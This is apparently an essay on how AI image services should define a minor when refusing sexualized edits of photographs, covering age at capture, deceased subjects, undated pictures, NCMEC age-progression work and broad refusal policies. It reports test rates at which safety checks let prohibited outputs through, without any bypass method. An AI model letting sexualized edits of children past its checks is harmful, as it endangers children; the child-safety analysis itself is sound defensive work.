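- A person counts as a minor if they were under 18 in any source photograph, or if they appear to be under 18 in the output.
- This applies whether or not the person is still alive.
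- If the output shows several people, one minor is enough.
- Source photographs include every photograph from which an uploaded picture derives, in whole or in part.
- If no reliable record gives a person's age in a source photograph, they count as under 18 unless they appear to be at least 25 in it. If a record allows more than one age, the youngest counts.
- An unknown age is a reason to refuse the edit, but not in itself a reason to suspend or report the user.

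The U.S. federal definition of an identifiable minor also combines two conditions, but they are the person's age when the photograph was taken and their age when it was edited. It therefore needs a separate rule for an adult who is edited to look like a child.

#### People who have died

A girl who died at nine in 1970 has no present age, so a rule based on the subject's age when the photograph is edited would need some way to assign her one. If her age were counted from her date of birth, she would have become an adult about nine years after her death. If her age at death were used, she would remain nine, but a man photographed at nine who died at 80 would count as an adult. The proposed rule avoids this choice because it uses the subject's age in the photograph, which is nine for both of them.

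The drawback is that nobody can ever permit a sexualized edit of the girl's photograph, not even her family or a film-maker with a serious purpose. For people photographed as adults, families and estates may have more say. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* reports that OpenAI paused videos depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate asked it to. An estate can reasonably object on a dead adult's behalf, but that does not mean it could consent to a sexual picture of him as a boy.

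#### Several photographs or several people

Because the rule refers to "any" source photograph, the youngest age counts. If someone trained a model on pictures of a woman at 10, 14 and 39, the age that counts is 10. Averaging the ages would give 21, an adult age, even though two of the pictures show her as a child.

This rule restricts people who train a model on pictures of themselves from their whole lives. If a woman's 50 training photographs included one school portrait, the rule would ban every sexualized output, including one that shows her at 40. She would need a separate model trained only on photographs of her as an adult.

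A similar problem arises when a couple's beach photograph also shows their young daughter. The proposed wording would require refusing a sexualized edit of the couple if she remained in the picture. Wellcome Collection's *Relevant legislation*, a summary of UK law from a London museum and library, gives some support for this by including a sexual act "with or in the presence of a child" in its list of features of prohibited images. OpenAI's 2025 classifier also gave priority to the child in pictures showing both adults and children.

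#### An edit of an earlier edit

Suppose a relative uses age progression to see how the girl in the 2004 portrait might look at 25, and someone else later asks a service to sexualize the result. If only the uploaded file counts as the source, the rule would not cover this request, because she looks like an adult before and after the second edit, even though the picture began as a child's portrait.

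The phrase "in whole or in part" adapts wording in the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, which covers certain images "derived from the whole or part" of a photograph, or from a combination of several. The phrase gives a definite answer to anyone who knows the picture's history, which a service often does not.

Some AI companies now mark their outputs. OpenAI, for example, adds C2PA metadata (a standard record of a file's origin) and SynthID (an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind) to images from ChatGPT Images 2.5. These marks can help show that a picture came from an AI system, but OpenAI does not describe either as a record of the subject's age. If a service finds a mark but cannot trace the original, it has to treat the age at capture as unknown. A young adult who retouched her own portrait might therefore have to supply the original.

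#### Unknown dates

Many family photographs have no date, or only a year. In a picture labelled "2008", the person born in March 1990 was 17 if she posed before her birthday and 18 otherwise. If every day of that year is equally likely, the chance that she was 17 is roughly one in five. The proposed rule counts her as 17, so it will usually be wrong about pictures with that label.

For a picture with no record at all, the cost of the threshold falls mainly on people in their early twenties.

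The 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse also has a rule for uncertain ages, in its article *General provisions on assistance, support and protection measures for child victims*. If a victim's age is uncertain and there are reasons to believe the person is a child, member states must presume that they are and give them immediate access to help. If the presumption is wrong, an adult gets some extra support. In a criminal trial, the same presumption could help convict an innocent person, so the article is not a model for every decision about age. A cautious presumption is reasonable for sexualized edits because refusing one is a fairly small burden.

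The decision to refuse an edit should be separate from the decision to punish the user. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, ChatGPT stops the conversation when it identifies a request for CSAM, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. The user can appeal, but an appeal does not automatically restore access. A 22-year-old woman should not risk this just because she cannot prove when her own photograph was taken. Separating the two decisions does mean that some people who upload undated pictures of 17-year-olds will escape a report. A picture that plainly shows a child of eight is easier to judge because its exact date does not matter.

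### Can someone else check the answer?

"A minor is anyone who should be treated as a minor" is circular, because a reader has to know the answer before using it. "Anyone under 18" is better because it gives a number. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* uses that limit but, like the company's usage policy, does not specify the date on which age is measured.

The parts of such a rule can be kept separate, as in the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, which tests whether someone was a child at the relevant time. Parliament raised the age limit from 16 to 18 without having to change the rest of the test.

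Under the proposed rule, another person can check the age at capture from a birth date and the date of the photograph. Depicted age needs a stated test of how old the person looks to viewers. For example, a company might decide that a person appears to be under 18 if at least a quarter of trained reviewers judge them to be. The reviewers should see only the edited image, because knowing that the woman was 14 in the source photograph would influence their answers.

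A service could not assemble reviewers for every request, but it could have them judge a sample of lawful pictures and measure how often its software disagrees with them. Reviewers will differ about a childlike face on an adult body, but anyone can count their votes. The English test of predominant impression does not produce a count. The lack of one matters less in a court, which can hear arguments about a single picture.

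The word "sexualized" can also make the rule circular. If a company defines a sexualized edit as one that would be unsuitable for a child, it must decide whether the person is a child before it can tell whether the rule applies. The definition should describe only what the picture shows. Wellcome Collection's list includes one useful feature, a focus on the genitals or anal region, which a reviewer can recognise whatever the person's age. It also includes "grossly offensive or obscene", which depends much more on the reviewer's reaction.

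A definition could cover any output that shows a sexual act or pose, focuses on a sexual part of the body, or adds nudity or revealing clothing. Restoring a snapshot of a toddler in the bath or colourising a news photograph of a naked child fleeing an air raid would fall outside it, because neither edit adds nudity. A restored abuse photograph would still be covered, because a sexual act, pose or focus counts even if the source already showed it.

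This wording has drawbacks as well. Deciding what counts as a "sexual pose" requires judgement, so a company would need to publish written examples. The rule would also stop a swimming club from editing a photo of a fully dressed child to show the child in a swimsuit for a poster.

### Ordinary edits of childhood photographs

Under this definition, a service needs to work out someone's age only if the requested edit is sexualized. Parents whose daughter died at six might ask for a memorial portrait made from three undated snapshots. Her death, the multiple sources and the missing dates do not matter because the portrait is not sexual. A museum can likewise colourise a 1910 photograph of children outside a mill without finding out who they were.

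The best-documented example comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose artists have altered photographs of missing children since 1989. NCMEC's *20 Years of Not Knowing* (2026) describes a new picture of Trenton Duckett, who disappeared from his Florida home at age two, that shows him at 22. He was a minor in the original photograph, would be an adult at the time of the edit, and looks like an adult in the edited picture.

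In another case, all three ages are under 18. Terry Boswell's son disappeared at three, and NCMEC's *New Image Seeks New Leads in Search for Terry "Trey" Boswell* (2026) announced an age-progressed picture four years later. If the rule for sexualized edits applied to every edit, it would stop both pictures.

NCMEC makes a new picture every two years until the child would be 18, then every five years, because faces change less in adulthood. The artists study photographs of the child's parents and siblings, ideally at the age the child would be now, and combine the relatives' features with what they know about how faces develop. Each picture takes about eight hours. According to NCMEC's *Watching Your Child Grow Up in Pictures*, the organisation waits ten days for approval from the family and the police before it adds the picture to the child's poster.

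These steps address the edit's risks better than an age limit would. The artists know who is asking and why, and the people closest to the case can object. A general image service usually lacks this information, but it does not need a police check for minor repairs such as removing a scratch.

By August 2026 the artists had made more than 8,060 aged pictures, and 2,120 of the children in them had been found. These numbers don't give a success rate, because one child may have many pictures. *'We want to show who they are'* (2018) reports that some children's pictures had already been updated 12 times. NCMEC also credits the pictures with only some of the recoveries. Some individual cases are convincing, though. Joseph Carson's father abducted him at three, and four years later a customer in a car parts shop saw the boy's aged picture on a screen and recognised him and his father in the shop.

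The same programme had produced more than 500 facial reconstructions of unidentified dead children by 2018. These children have no present age, and the artists may not know their dates of birth. A service that required a date of birth before making any picture of a child would rule out this work.

A rule requiring the subject's consent would cause similar problems. *Rebuilding faces and identifying tattoos, AI joins the search for the missing* (Esquivel, 2026) describes Héctor Flores, a Mexican father whose son disappeared in 2021 at the age of 19. Two years later, relatives' groups used AI to animate a photograph of the son and give him a synthetic voice that asked the authorities to find him. Nobody could ask the son for permission, or even say whether he was alive and had a current age. OpenAI required people who animated family photographs with Sora to attest that the people pictured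 had consented, which Flores could not have truthfully done for his son.

Ordinary edits can still do harm by being inaccurate. OK! Magazine's *A Viral Trend Making Fun of AI-Generated Age Progressions Has Spread Online* (2026) reports that advocates for missing people worry that consumer AI pictures mislead the public. One charity fears that somebody might meet a missing person and rule them out because their face does not match the picture. Clearly labelling the picture as an estimate would help more than a rule about age.

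### Should a service refuse every edit of a childhood photograph?

OpenAI has tried a broad refusal more than once. In March 2025, it did not let ChatGPT users edit realistic pictures of children. It also told a U.S. senator that it would bar uploads showing minors while it tested Sora's editing of pictures and videos.

The best argument for such a ban is that it does not depend on recognising a sexual request. OpenAI tested its 2025 safeguards on 364 examples involving erotic content, chosen by human testers, and 2.1% ended in a prohibited output. Its separate classifier for uploads correctly labelled 97% of realistic pictures of children. If both checks worked as well on childhood photographs as they did in these tests, and failed independently, about 6 in 10,000 sexualized requests would get past both, compared with 210 in 10,000 if only the sexual-content safeguards applied. The real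 benefit is probably smaller, since both checks might fail on a teenager who looks like an adult. A second check is still valuable because a failure could produce a sexual picture of a child.

A broad ban also prevents some harm that is not sexual, such as a cruel edit of a classmate's photograph, and the service does not have to decide what counts as a sexual pose.

The ban mostly blocks legitimate edits, because almost everyone has childhood photographs and hardly anyone who wants to edit one has a sexual purpose. It also affects adults whom the software mistakes for children. In OpenAI's test, one in five pictures that the classifier labelled as a realistic child was something else. More than a quarter of the test pictures were realistic pictures of children, and if that share is smaller among ordinary uploads, a larger share of the refusals will be mistakes.

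A company can use the same classifier without refusing every edit. OpenAI says Sora 2 set tighter limits on what users made from an upload that might show a minor. The same approach to photographs would let the 36-year-old repair her school portrait while the service checked more strictly for sexual content. A wrong label would matter only if her request came near those limits.

Refusing only sexualized edits is therefore the better permanent rule for a service that checks the photograph, the request and the output. A broad ban is easier to defend when a new system's checks are weak, as long as the company treats the ban as temporary and states what test result would end it. OpenAI did not specify such a result for its 2025 restriction.
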